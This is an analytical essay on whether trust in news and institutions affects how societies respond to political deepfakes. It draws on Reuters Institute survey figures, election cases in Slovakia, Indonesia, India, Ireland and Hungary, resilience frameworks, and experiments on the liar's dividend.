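# Does trust in institutions change how societies respond to deepfakes?

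## What the question asks and how trust is measured

A deepfake is an audio recording, image or video made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they never said or did. Deepfakes are one kind of synthetic media, which includes any audio, image, video or text made or altered with AI. Deepfakes of politicians became easy to make in the early 2020s, when voice-cloning tools began to need only a short sample of someone's speech. They have since appeared in election campaigns in many countries, including Slovakia, Indonesia, India, Ireland and Hungary.

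People can make two opposite mistakes about a recording. The first is deception, in which they believe a fake. For example, listeners might accept a recording in which a party leader seems to plan to rig the vote, although the leader never said those words. The second is dismissal, in which they reject something real. For example, a minister recorded asking for a bribe might claim that AI made the recording, and enough voters might dismiss it for the minister to stay in office. Researchers call the minister's benefit from this dismissal the liar's dividend.

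Researchers have to count both believing fakes and rejecting real recordings, because a society can avoid one mistake by making the other. If they counted only deceptions, a country where people rejected every recording would rank as the best defended in the world, even though nobody there would believe a genuine recording of a corrupt minister.

This is why it helps to keep scepticism and cynicism apart, though everyday speech often runs them together. A sceptic who hears the leaked recording asks who published it, whether a newspaper with something to lose has confirmed it, and whether the other person on the tape admits to the conversation. A cynic says that they all lie and leaves it there. Both may end up doubting the same fake. Only the sceptic can also end up accepting the real tape. (Psychologists capture much of the same difference by separating discernment, the ability to tell true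 items from false ones, from response bias, a general leaning towards calling things true or calling them false.)

The hardest cases are synthetic media shocks, in which a widely noticed fake, or a claim that something real is fake, appears suddenly at a politically sensitive time. In Slovakia in 2023, a fake recording of a party leader came out shortly before a parliamentary election. Police and civil-society fact-checkers quickly identified it as a deepfake, but it still became the most viral social media post of the campaign, according to the Reuters Institute's *Slovakia* page for 2024. A cheapfake, which is real footage that somebody has cut, slowed down or mislabelled, can have the same effect without AI, and a public's reaction to a cheapfake is often a fair guide to how it will react to a deepfake.

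Most people can't examine a suspected deepfake themselves, so they rely on a broadcaster, the police, the election authority, a fact-checker or a friend. Trust in these sources therefore seems to matter a great deal, though people disagree about whether it helps or harms. The goal is epistemic resilience, a society's ability to keep forming accurate beliefs and correct false ones while false material is circulating.

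### Trust and trustworthiness

Institutional trust is the share of people who say they rely on bodies such as government, courts, election authorities and the news media. Media trust is the part that concerns news. Trustworthiness is whether an institution deserves that reliance. It is separate from trust, since people may trust a state broadcaster that repeats the government's line and distrust a careful newspaper.

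Nobody has a good international measure of trustworthiness. Trust is easier to measure because researchers can ask people about it. For trust in news, the standard source is the *Digital News Report*, which the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford publishes every June. The 2026 edition covered nearly 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the Hungarian news site Telex (2026), or about 2,000 people per market.

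For the central question, respondents say how far they agree that you can trust most news most of the time. The share who agree becomes the country's figure for trust in news. People who neither agree nor disagree don't count towards it, so a figure of 19% does not mean that the other 81% actively distrust the news. The figure also doesn't distinguish sceptics who think a handful of outlets are excellent and the rest are rubbish from cynics who think all of them are rubbish, because both will disagree with the statement.

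The polling company YouGov put the questionnaire to online panels between mid-January and the end of February 2026. According to the Reuters Institute's *Methodology*, YouGov fills quotas for age, gender and region in every market, and for education in all but five, then weights the results towards census figures. In 13 markets, including the United States, Australia and much of Western Europe, it also matches the sample to how people voted at the last national election. It doesn't do this in the other 35, so where trust in the press splits along party lines, a sample that leans slightly towards one party could skew the trust figure.

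Since YouGov does not draw its respondents at random, the Institute can't compute an ordinary margin of error. Instead, as a rule of thumb, it does not treat differences of two percentage points or less as meaningful, either between countries or between years. The samples also under-represent older and poorer people, and they include only people who are online. Excluding people who are offline hardly matters in Northern and Western Europe, where internet use typically exceeds 95%, but it matters more in India, where only about 70% of people are online.

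### The figures

Average trust across the 48 markets was 37% in 2026, the lowest in 11 years, according to the Reuters Institute's *Alarm bells are ringing in my brain*, an account of the survey's Indian launch. Hungary was lowest at 17%, down five points from the year before. The Reuters Institute's 2026 country pages, each titled with the country's name, put trust at 19% in Slovakia, 32% in Indonesia, 39% in India and 63% in Finland. Finland's figure was among the highest anywhere, even after a four-point fall.

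Those are this year's numbers, but several of the incidents cited in arguments about deepfakes are older. The 2023 figure for Slovakia comes from that year's edition of the Reuters Institute's *Slovakia* page, and the 2024 figures come from the institute's *India* (2024) and *Indonesia* (2024). Jane Suiter of Dublin City University (DCU) reported Ireland's 2025 figure in the survey's Irish commentary, and DCU's *News avoidance at highest it has ever been in Ireland* gives the 2026 figure.

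| Country | Election | Trust in news in the election year | Trust in news in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | Parliamentary, September 2023 | 27% | 19% |
| Indonesia | Presidential, February 2024 | 35% | 32% |
| India (mostly English-speaking internet users) | Parliamentary, April to June 2024 | 41% | 39% |
| Ireland | Presidential, October 2025 | 51% | 42% |
| Hungary | Parliamentary, April 2026 | 17% | 17% |

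YouGov collected the election-year figures for Slovakia, Ireland and Hungary before each country voted, so they describe the public that encountered the deepfakes and cannot reflect any damage the deepfakes did. The timing is less clear for Indonesia, because its vote on 14 February 2024 fell in the weeks when the survey usually runs.

The incidents in the table happened in countries where between 17% and 51% of people trusted the news, so low trust is not a precondition for an incident. The table wouldn't be a fair test of much else, because each country was included because a fake drew attention there.

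 The elections in which nobody noticed a fake are missing, and a proper test would need those as well.

Small changes over time may also be noise. Trust in news in Slovakia fell from 27% in 2023 to 25% in 2024, 23% in 2025 and 19% in 2026. Under the Institute's rule, neither of the first two drops is meaningful by itself, since each is only two points, but the total fall of eight points in three years is well outside the noise. India's two-point fall since 2024 could be noise, and India ranked eighteenth in both years.

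### Why India's figure cannot stand for India

The Indian figure requires more caution than the others because YouGov's sample represents younger English-speakers. Respondents could choose a Hindi questionnaire, but the vast majority answered in English. The Reuters Institute describes them as a small part of a much larger and more varied news audience, and notes that India has 780 languages.

People outside that subset probably differ in ways that matter here. Three in ten Indians are not online, and many more use the internet only in Hindi, Tamil, Marathi or another Indian language. They depend more on television and print. Respondents in the sample have high trust in long-established print publishers and public broadcasters, so a sample with more television viewers and newspaper readers might show more trust than 39%, though this is a guess. Respondents also use newer news sources than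 most people (22% get news from chatbots, against 10% globally), so they may encounter synthetic media in different places from other people.

Indonesia has a milder version of the same problem, with 73% of its people online and a sample that leans urban. Two surveys also gave very different results for its trust in media in 2024. SEAToday's *Indonesia Ranked Second Most Trusted Country for Media 2024* reported that Indonesia scored 70 on the Trust Barometer, a yearly online survey by the public relations firm Edelman, ranking second of 28 countries, behind China. The Reuters Institute put it at 35%, joint twenty-sixth of 47.

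Part of the gap must come from the wording. Edelman asks how far people trust the media, as an institution, to do what is right, which is easier to agree to than trusting most news most of the time. But if the wording only made everyone more generous, all the scores would rise and the order of countries would stay roughly the same. The order changes too, partly because the two lists of countries differ. A researcher who sorts countries into high-trust and low-trust groups will put Indonesia in one group with Edelman's numbers and in the other with the Institute's, and could reach opposite conclusions from the same experiment.

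Neither survey gives a national picture, because both are online. Face-to-face surveys come closer because they reach people who have never joined an online panel, and they cover government as well as the press. The World Values Survey has interviewed people in both countries, and Lokniti, a research programme at the Centre for the Study of Developing Societies in Delhi, interviews people in India. But these surveys measure confidence in each institution, so their results can't simply replace the 39% or the 32% in a comparison with Finland.

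All the figures above cover only trust in news. Someone may distrust newspapers and trust the police, or the reverse, so in a shock it matters a lot which of them says the recording is fake.

### General trust and trust in particular outlets

Overall trust in news can also fall while people go on trusting the outlets they know. In Indonesia, it dropped from 36% to 32% in 2026, but trust in most of the individual brands in the survey did not fall.

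Janet Steele, the academic who writes the Institute's Indonesian commentary, has a plausible explanation. Indonesians speak of "homeless" media, meaning social media accounts that use bots to copy stories from legitimate news sites and sometimes sensationalise them until they are inaccurate. Some readers can't tell these accounts from real outlets. If they fill a reader's feed, "most news" does become less reliable for that reader, and the reader's honest answer to the survey question changes even though the national newspapers are as good as they were last year.

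In Indonesia, trust in news also fell by four points in 2024, but trust fell for every brand with earlier data, including by eight points each for Kompas and CNN. The same four-point drop can therefore come from people losing trust in the country's leading newsrooms or from disgust at everything around them.

For deepfakes, it matters a lot whether people who distrust news in general still trust a particular outlet. A voter who thinks the internet is full of junk but still believes one broadcaster can turn to it when a suspicious recording appears, while a voter who believes no outlet has no such source. Ireland looks more like the first case, since DCU reported that Irish people continue to trust major news brands while losing trust in news generally. Slovakia in 2026 looks more like the second, because the news channel TA3 was the only one of 15 brands that more than half of respondents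 found trustworthy.

Trust figures for brands and figures from the general question shouldn't be subtracted from each other. Respondents score brands from 0 to 10, and the Institute counts scores of 6 or higher as trust and excludes people who have never heard of the brand. The general question uses a different scale and includes everyone.

### Whether the trust is deserved

The Institute says its scores are people's subjective judgements and warns against reading them as a measure of quality. The World Press Freedom Index provides a rough outside check. In it, the campaign group Reporters Without Borders ranks 180 countries using expert assessments. Here are the 2026 figures for the four countries, side by side.

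| Country | Press freedom rank, 2026 | Trust in news, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 6th | 63% |
| Slovakia | 37th | 19% |
| Indonesia | 129th | 32% |
| India (mostly English-speaking internet users) | 157th | 39% |

Finland has a free press that people trust, as one would hope. But Indonesia's press is less free than Slovakia's, and Indonesians trust the news more. Three countries can't establish a general rule, and press freedom is only a proxy for trustworthiness, because reporters can be careless in a free press or scrupulous under pressure. Still, the comparison makes it hard to maintain that people's trust in the news follows how freely their journalists work.

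Slovakia also shows why a low trust figure is hard to interpret, because some of the distrust there looks reasonable. A 2024 law gave the choice of director-general at the public broadcaster, STVR, to a council dominated by figures loyal to the government. The new director-general then cancelled several long-running programmes of political discussion, fact-checking and satire. Chlebcová Hečková and Smith, who write the Slovak commentary, described the change in 2025 as the broadcaster's "effective capture by the state". Trust in STVR has fallen by ten points since just before the reform, and viewers' most common complaint is that political or other interests influence its coverage.

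But politicians have also tried to make Slovaks distrust journalists who had done nothing to earn it. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, Slovak politicians and parties, notably the ruling party Smer, placed more than 500 advertisements on Meta's platforms attacking or discrediting journalists or campaign groups. The 19% reflects both kinds of distrust, and the survey doesn't separate them. They should have very different effects when a deepfake appears. People who have stopped believing a captured broadcaster are probably harder to mislead, at least by that broadcaster, while people who turned against independent newspapers because of the advertisements have lost a source that could have told them the recording was fake.

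Slovakia ranked 17th for press freedom in 2023, when trust was 27%, and by 2026 both had fallen a long way. So press freedom and trust can fall together within one country even when they correlate poorly across several.

### Comparing people and comparing countries

That last pattern is an example of a general problem in nearly all the evidence on trust and deepfakes. Researchers can ask whether people with low trust fall for fakes more often, which compares individuals, or whether low-trust countries do, which compares societies. These questions sound alike but can have opposite answers.

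An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose researchers play the same fake recording to 100 people in each of two countries.

| | People who trust the news | People who do not | Believe the fake, of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60 people, of whom 30% believe the fake | 40 people, of whom 20% believe it | 26 |
| Country B | 20 people, of whom 50% believe the fake | 80 people, of whom 40% believe it | 42 |

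In both countries, trusting people are easier to fool by ten points, but the high-trust country is much less easily fooled overall (26 compared with 42). Researchers would therefore conclude that trust makes people gullible if they studied only individuals, or that it protects them if they studied only national averages.

Country A may do better because its fact-checkers work fast and enough people listen to them that corrections reach even those who distrust the news, through friends and family. In that case, the country's level of trust protects everyone in it, including people who have no trust themselves. Or country A may have better schools and more experience of fakes, and its high trust has nothing to do with the result. The numbers in the table fit both explanations. The difference matters for policy because, on these figures, if country B persuaded all of its citizens to trust the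 news and nothing else changed, 50 of them would believe the fake instead of 42.

Real differences in trust within a country can be as large as those between countries. In Ireland in 2026, 33% of people aged 18 to 24 trusted the news, compared with 52% of those aged 65 and over. That 19-point gap is wider than the one between Slovakia and Indonesia. If young Irish people turned out to be better at spotting deepfakes, that alone wouldn't show that low trust was the reason, because they also differ from older people in how much time they have spent around AI-generated video.

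The trouble is worse with countries because there are so few of them and they differ in so many ways. Finland and Slovakia are 44 points apart on trust, but they also differ in press freedom, in the strength of their public broadcasters and in how their politicians talk about journalists. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would need a country where trust changed while these other factors did not. In Slovakia trust has changed considerably since 2023, but so have the other factors, and no study has yet separated their effects in any country.

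## The view that low trust makes people easier to deceive

An imaginary voter illustrates the case for this view. She stopped following the national broadcaster some years ago because she thinks it covers for the government. She still wants to follow the news, so she reads a partisan news site and belongs to her cousin's messaging group. Three days before an election, someone in the group posts a deepfake recording of the interior minister apparently arranging for some ballot boxes to go missing.

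People who hold this view think distrust makes a person more likely to encounter a fake, believe it, and reject a correction. Suppose a woman who distrusts the government and the main broadcaster hears a fake recording of a minister in a group she belongs to. On this view, she is in the group because of her distrust, and she finds the recording easy to believe because she already thinks ministers do this sort of thing. When the broadcaster reports that evening that the clip is fake, she ignores the report, because she thinks the broadcaster covers for the government and would call the clip fake even if it were real. Her neighbour, who trusts the broadcaster, would probably never have heard the clip, and would have stopped believing it after the evening news if she had.

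This can happen even to an intelligent, diligent voter who reasons sensibly from what she believes about the people in charge.

### Where distrustful people get their news

There is good evidence that distrust and alternative news go together, and each probably causes the other. Andersen, Shehata and Andersson (2023), in *Alternative News Orientation and Trust in Mainstream Media*, surveyed Swedes in four waves and found that as people turned towards alternative news sites, their trust in mainstream media fell, and vice versa. Tsfati, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2025), in *An asymmetrical reinforcing spiral?*, followed 3,540 people over four surveys and found that using right-wing alternative media consistently lowered trust in the mainstream. In Nordmedia Network's *Distrust, Ideology, and the Turn to Alternative Media*, the researcher Steen-Johnsen guesses that people both seek out what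 they already believe and change because of what they read.

A spiral like that would let a little distrust grow into a lot, which fits this view. But it also means the partisan sites could be causing much of the deception and some of the distrust. If so, a country with low trust and few such sites might have few deceived people.

"Diversion" is also a bit strong, because Andersen and colleagues found that people add alternative news to traditional news rather than replacing it. The imaginary voter therefore probably still sees the evening bulletin, and what matters is whether she believes it. *The electoral misinformation nexus* (Mont Alverne, 2024) also cites several studies suggesting that known false sources make up a small part of most people's media use. Closed messaging groups may be worse than websites, because fact-checkers can't see what circulates in them, but the two panel surveys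 covered alternative news and can't show whether this is true.

### Believing the worst of officials

The best direct evidence that distrust makes false stories more believable comes from the 2017 German election. *Mistrust, Disinforming News, and Vote Choice* reports a survey of 989 people, conducted about two months before the vote, in early September and just after election day. In each round, respondents rated how believable they found false headlines, from 0 (certainly false) to 4 (certainly true). The survey used 19 headlines in total, all of which fact-checkers had found circulating online, including one claiming that the EU would abolish cash in 2018.

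People who trusted the news media less at the start believed the false headlines more at the end, and so did people who trusted politics less. Both results held after the researchers allowed for people's earlier beliefs, political ideology and news habits. The effects were modest. One standard deviation less trust in the news went with 0.11 standard deviations more belief in the headlines, and the figure for trust in politics was 0.13.

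Nearly all the false headlines attacked migrants, the EU or mainstream politicians, so Germans who distrusted the government would find them agreeable. The study can't show whether the same people would have believed a fake that favored the government. The researchers included true headlines only to disguise the false ones, so it is unclear whether distrustful people were worse at telling true from false or just more willing to believe any headline. The study also used only written headlines, and a cloned voice might affect people differently.

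### Why a correction can fail

Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, shows why the same correction can work on one listener and fail on another. Suppose a listener gives a clip a 50% chance of being real, and then an outlet calls it fake. What she should believe next depends on two guesses about the outlet, namely how often it calls fakes fake and how often it calls real clips fake. (The numbers here are illustrative. Nobody has measured them.)

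A trusting listener thinks the outlet labels 90% of fakes and only 5% of real clips as fake. Out of 100 fakes and 100 real clips, she expects it to label 90 fakes and 5 real clips as fake. Since 5 of those 95 clips are real, the label lowers her belief that this clip is real from 50% to about 5%.

A wary listener also thinks the outlet calls 90% of fakes "fake", but suspects it says the same of 60% of real clips. Out of 100 fake and 100 real clips, she expects it to call 150 "fake", 60 of them real, so her belief that the clip is real falls only to 40%. A hostile listener thinks the outlet calls 80% of fakes and 95% of real clips "fake", because she believes it denies genuine evidence most firmly. She expects it to call 175 clips "fake", 95 of them real, so the correction raises her belief to about 54%.

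The formula is the same calculation in symbols:

P(real, given that the outlet says "fake") = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the listener's starting belief that the clip is real, r is how often she thinks the outlet calls real clips fake, and f is how often she thinks it calls fake clips fake. The correction lowers her belief only if f is larger than r, and leaves it unchanged if they are equal.

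The wary listener discounts the outlet's corrections only because she suspects it also denounces real clips, not because she doubts it can catch fakes. An outlet that once called a genuine scandal a fabrication therefore loses much of its power to correct, however good its forensic work is. Confirming a real recording that embarrasses its own side should make an outlet's corrections somewhat more persuasive.

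Distrust of officials makes this worse by raising the listener's initial belief that the clip is real. The table shows the results for a listener who already gave the clip an 80% chance of being real because it fits her view of ministers. The last column is for someone who doubted it from the start.

| Listener | Belief after the correction, starting at 50% | Starting at 80% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
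| Trusting | 5% | 18% | 1% |
| Wary | 40% | 73% | 14% |
| Hostile | 54% | 83% | 23% |

Her response also depends on whether she distrusts outlets individually or as a group. If the wary listener starts at 50%, the first outlet's verdict lowers her belief to 40%, and the same verdict from a second outlet that she rates the same way but considers independent lowers it to about 31%. If she thinks both outlets take instructions from the same ministry, she learns nothing new from the second verdict and stays at 40%.

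Some real people resemble the hostile listener, though not exactly. Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020), in *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, cite earlier findings that strong partisans distrust fact-checking sites and accuse them of bias.

### Whether distrust protects against the fake too

The main objection is that a distrustful person should distrust the fake as well. Somebody who thinks everyone lies has no reason to make an exception for an anonymous recording in her cousin's group. The last column of the table is her case. She starts at 20%, the correction barely helps because she is wary of the outlet, and she still ends up at 14%, which is better than a wary listener who began with an open mind. (She would treat a genuine recording in the same way, which is a different problem.)

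Proponents reply that distrust is selective. People who say they trust nobody usually mean they distrust the government, the big newspapers and the public broadcaster. They may find a source more credible because those institutions reject it. The Germans in the 2017 panel who distrusted the press did not extend that doubt to the false headlines.

Direct evidence on whether distrust is selective is mixed. *Do alternative media users distrust all mainstream news or only some?* (Brems, 2026) reports a survey of 1,518 Danes about seven mainstream outlets. Users of left-wing alternative media were selective, with lower trust than other Danes only in outlets with a right-leaning reputation. Users of right-wing alternative media had lower trust in mainstream outlets of every leaning. Both groups still had fairly high trust overall, especially in public service news, so they would probably give some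 credence to a correction from a Danish public broadcaster. Denmark is a high-trust country, though, and the same may not hold in Hungary.

Some distrust does seem to be general. PsyPost's *People with a higher conspiracy mentality have a general tendency to judge* (2022) describes experiments in which people rated the trustworthiness of strangers' faces. Those more inclined to believe in conspiracies gave lower ratings whether the researchers had made the face look trustworthy, untrustworthy or neutral. If that suspicion extends to anonymous accounts, it would protect them a little. However, the faces had no political content, and even people who are suspicious of strangers may believe a recording that confirms what they already think of a minister.

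Evidence from France also gives the objectors some support. *Generational Differences in Digital Resilience in Four Countries* (Boulianne, 2026) found that French respondents were more likely to verify suspicious information. *Complicating the Resilience Model* (Boulianne, Tenove and Buffie, 2022), which surveyed France, Britain, Canada and the United States, had found that the French had the least confidence in their national news media. Distrust may make people check, but Boulianne attributes the checking to a cultural dislike of uncertainty, and evidence from one country can't show which explanation is right.

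### The resilience framework

These individual habits do not necessarily make a whole country vulnerable. The best-known attempt to explain what does is a framework that Humprecht and colleagues built for 18 Western democracies. They define a resilient country as one where disinformation, meaning deliberately misleading content, reaches few people, and where those it does reach are less inclined to support it or pass it on. They propose seven conditions that make a country more or less resilient.

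| Condition | How the researchers measured it | Less resilient when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Populist communication | Populist parties' vote share and its change over ten years; leaders' speeches | High |
| Polarisation | Experts' ratings of divisions in society and among online news outlets | High |
| Trust in news | Trust in news overall and in the news people use themselves | Low |
| Public broadcasting | Public television's market share and public funding | Weak |
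| Shared media | Share of people using the most popular news source | Low |
| Online market | Number of internet users | Large |
| Social media | Use of social media to get and share news | High |

To put the conditions on one scale, the researchers averaged the measures under each and converted the result to a z-score, a country's distance from the average in standard deviations. They flipped the signs where necessary so that a higher score always meant more resilience. Then they used cluster analysis on the seven scores to group countries with similar profiles.

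The countries fell into three groups. The resilient group was Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The polarised group was Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, which had lower trust and relied more on social media for news. The United States was in a group of its own because of its huge market, weak public broadcasting and fragmented audience. The groups cover only 17 countries, and Boulianne and colleagues complain that France's place is unclear.

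The framework predicts more exposure to disinformation in low-trust countries, other things being equal. But other things are rarely equal. In these data, countries with high trust also tended to be less polarised (a correlation of 0.66) and less populist (0.54). A low-trust country could still rate as fairly resilient if it had a small market and a strong public broadcaster.

The researchers tested the framework against a survey question that asked people whether, in the past week, they had come across stories that were "completely made-up for political or commercial reasons". The seven conditions explained 83% of the variation among the 18 countries, and low trust was among the strongest predictors. However, seven unrelated variables would explain about 40% by chance. The survey question is a bigger problem, because people who believe a fake won't report having seen one, and people who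 think newspapers invent everything will report true stories as made-up. High reported exposure in a low-trust country might therefore mean that people there reject many true stories, rather than that they are easier to deceive.

People also remember such stories poorly. Respondents in the German panel said they had come across 11.5% of the false headlines and 10.9% of headlines the researchers had made up.

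When Humprecht and colleagues replaced the survey answers with experts' ratings of how much disinformation governments and parties spread, the seven conditions explained only 40% of the variation. Populism and social media use were significant predictors, but trust in news no longer was.

Later tests have had mixed results. Chan, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Discovery of News and Perceived Misinformation Exposure*, analysed 91,061 people in 46 countries on six continents and found that people in higher-trust countries reported less exposure. The sample is far bigger, but the study still measures what people think they have seen. Humprecht, Esser and colleagues studied people's willingness to spread disinformation in six countries, and found that heavy social media use, alternative media use and support for populist parties mattered across countries. Trust in the news reduced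 this willingness only in Britain, according to the summary by Boulianne and colleagues.

The framework's largest omission is that it doesn't consider whether the media deserve trust. Dragomir, Rúas-Araújo and Horowitz, in *Beyond online disinformation*, point out that disinformation is not confined to the internet and that traditional outlets matter too. When *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* applied the framework to Hungary, Poland, Czechia and Slovakia alongside 16 other European countries, trust in news was no longer significantly linked with exposure to disinformation. Poland had the highest trust in news of the four, although its press had lost more independence than the Czech or Slovak press.

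The researchers added a measure of civil society and an index of media capture, meaning politicians' control over the media. Slovakia ranked as the most resilient of the four, on data that predate the change at its public broadcaster, and Hungary as the least resilient of all 20 countries. The paper concludes that trust in captured media makes a society more vulnerable. That is plausible, but the regression behind it fits ten terms to 20 countries, and its result is odd. Higher scores on the index mean less capture, so the coefficients imply that trust goes with less reported exposure mainly where politicians control the media most. Perhaps people who trust a captured broadcaster don't notice when it misleads them.

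The findings that fit this view least come from the four-country survey of 6,068 people by Boulianne and colleagues. People with more confidence in the national news media had heard of more false stories about Covid-19. They were also more likely to say they had shared misinformation, with the odds rising by about 18% for each step on a five-point scale of confidence. The link between confidence and sharing appeared in every country except Canada.

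Trusting people may pass on more falsehoods. But the survey asked whether people had ever shared misinformation, "even by accident", and people can answer yes only if they have learned that something they shared was false. The imaginary voter, who still thinks the minister's recording is real, would honestly answer no.

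## The view that low trust makes people dismiss everything

Now suppose the recording of the interior minister is real and he calls it a deepfake. The imaginary voter already thinks the worst of him, so she probably believes the recording. But many other people don't trust the newspapers that say it is genuine, and they decide that nobody can know whether it is.

Some researchers think the dismissal of real recordings is a greater danger than belief in fakes. A fake deceives only the people who hear it and believe it, while the knowledge that fakes exist gives any guilty politician an excuse to dismiss a real recording. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, argue that talk about disinformation is probably more common than disinformation itself. If so, more people may have occasion to doubt something real than to believe something false.

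The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron made this argument in a 2019 article and coined the term "liar's dividend". They expected the dividend to grow as more people learned about deepfakes. *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* argues that the decay of trust makes the excuse usable. The minister's supporters can also raise the doubt for him.

A denial may help the person who makes it even if it convinces nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander on trial at an international court who claims that the voice giving an unlawful order in a video is a clone of his. The judges may eventually reject the claim, but by then he has delayed the trial, forced an expensive argument between experts and given his allies something to repeat in public.

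### How a false denial pays

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) propose in *The Liar's Dividend* that a false denial can help a politician in two ways. It can make people unsure of the facts. In 2017 the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and that people should be patient. He never had to show that any particular image was false. A false denial can also rally supporters against the accuser. When tapes emerged of the American mayor Jim Fouts insulting women and Black people, he said that his opponents had released "phony" tapes to spoil a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. Experts confirmed that the tapes were real.

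The uncertainty that Dastis relied on can be put into numbers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as the probability, in a voter's mind, that a recording is fake even though it has passed a platform's deepfake detector. If q is the share of such recordings she thinks are fake, s the share of fakes she thinks the detector catches, and a the share of genuine recordings she thinks it flags by mistake, then Bayes' rule gives:

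Dividend = q × (1 − s) / (q × (1 − s) + (1 − q) × (1 − a))

In an illustrative case, a voter thinks that 10% of political recordings are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real recordings. She gives a recording that passes the detector about a 1% chance of being fake, which is too low to give anyone much excuse to dismiss it. If she comes to think that half of all recordings are fake, the chance rises to about 10%. If she also distrusts the platform, and guesses that its detector catches only 40% of fakes, it rises to about 39%. Alarm about deepfakes and distrust of the people who check them therefore increase each other's effect on her doubt.

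But the minister also needs people to believe his denial, and distrust makes that harder. Suppose a voter thinks there is an 80% chance that the tape is real before he speaks, and assumes that an innocent minister would always deny it. The effect of his denial then depends on how often she thinks a guilty minister would deny it too. If she thinks guilty ministers deny only one time in ten, his denial lowers her estimate to 29%. If she thinks they deny half the time, it falls to 67%. If she thinks they always deny, it stays at 80%, because she expected a denial whether or not the tape was real.

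So a lying politician benefits most when people distrust the press and fact-checkers but still trust him. Schiff and colleagues similarly suggest that people who distrust the media may come to see politicians as the more reliable source. Where people trust the press and politicians equally little, it is much less clear that lying helps a politician.

### The American experiments

Schiff and colleagues ran the main test of this view in five online survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made offensive remarks, mostly about race or gender. In three of the experiments, everyone read about the scandal. In the other two, some participants read a transcript and others watched the clip it came from.

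Participants then saw either no response from the politician or a false denial written by the researchers. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024) quotes a line from the denial meant to create uncertainty: "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The denial meant to rally supporters blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

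The table shows how much each denial raised that score, compared with silence, in the two experiments that used video as well as text. Effects are in standard deviations, and political psychologists usually call 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

| Denial | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Rallying supporters | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear gain | 0.14 |

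The denials worked against written reports. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial a couple of sentences long.

Both denials worked on nearly everyone, although the researchers had expected the uncertainty denial to work best on independents and the rallying denial on the politician's own party. The rallying denial raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the opposing party.

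It is less clear that the denials worked by making people disbelieve the story. In the last experiment, the researchers asked whether the politician had really said the words. About 44% of people who saw no response believed he had, compared with 36% after the uncertainty denial and 35% after the rallying one. In three earlier experiments, which used vaguer questions, belief did not clearly fall, though support generally rose. The vaguer questions may have missed a real change. Or some people may have still believed the story but liked a politician who hit back, in which case part of the liar's dividend does not depend on people dismissing the story.

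Another experiment raises a similar doubt about whether deepfakes have much to do with it. The researchers compared the uncertainty denial with an apology and with a flat denial that did not mention misinformation. The uncertainty denial beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations. Its lead over the flat denial was 0.06, which could easily be chance. Politicians have always denied things, and blaming misinformation may add little to the old method. (It is also possible that flat denials work better now than they used to, because everyone has heard of fake news.)

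The denials did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the uncertainty denial than after the apology, but that may be because a politician who apologises confirms that the journalists were right. Trust also had little room to fall, since only 23% to 33% of people who saw no denial agreed that they trusted the media in the four experiments that included silence. Participants saw only one or two denials each, so the results are weak evidence about a country where politicians make such denials every week.

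The experiments may overstate the effect on real voters, because participants read the denial immediately after the scandal, with no journalists following up. In one of them, adding a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim eliminated the gain, which was only 0.08 without it. But the politicians had all left office and the scandals were fairly mild, so a sitting president with a friendly television channel might benefit much more from a denial.

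### When the evidence is on video

The poor results against video are a problem for Chesney and Citron, whose argument was about deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues think people regard video as hard to fake, so they don't believe a politician who denies it. They also point out that the politician only had to call the text story false, but to deny the video he had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a more specific accusation and perhaps harder to accept. If people do believe video this readily, an honest politician will also have trouble convincing them that a deepfake is fake.

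Grohmann, Halle and Appel got a different result in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring through a speech. Half saw Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, and half saw Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative from Connecticut. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake.

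Falsely claiming that the video was a deepfake led to much higher ratings than apologizing. On a scale from 1 to 7 for leadership ability, Phelan scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01. These gaps are about one standard deviation, roughly five times the American effect for text. People who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video. For Phelan, the average rating was 5.21 after the claim and 4.09 after the apology, on a scale where 4 meant undecided and 7 meant manipulated.

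Better fakes might explain the change. By 2024 people had seen far more convincing synthetic video than in 2021, and had more reason to think a clip could be fake. The American data partly fit this explanation, since the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the 2021 experiment to 8% in 2022, and the only denial that worked against video did so in 2022. But that was the rallying denial, whereas the Germans read the uncertainty denial, which failed against video in both years. The 2022 experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was probably high.

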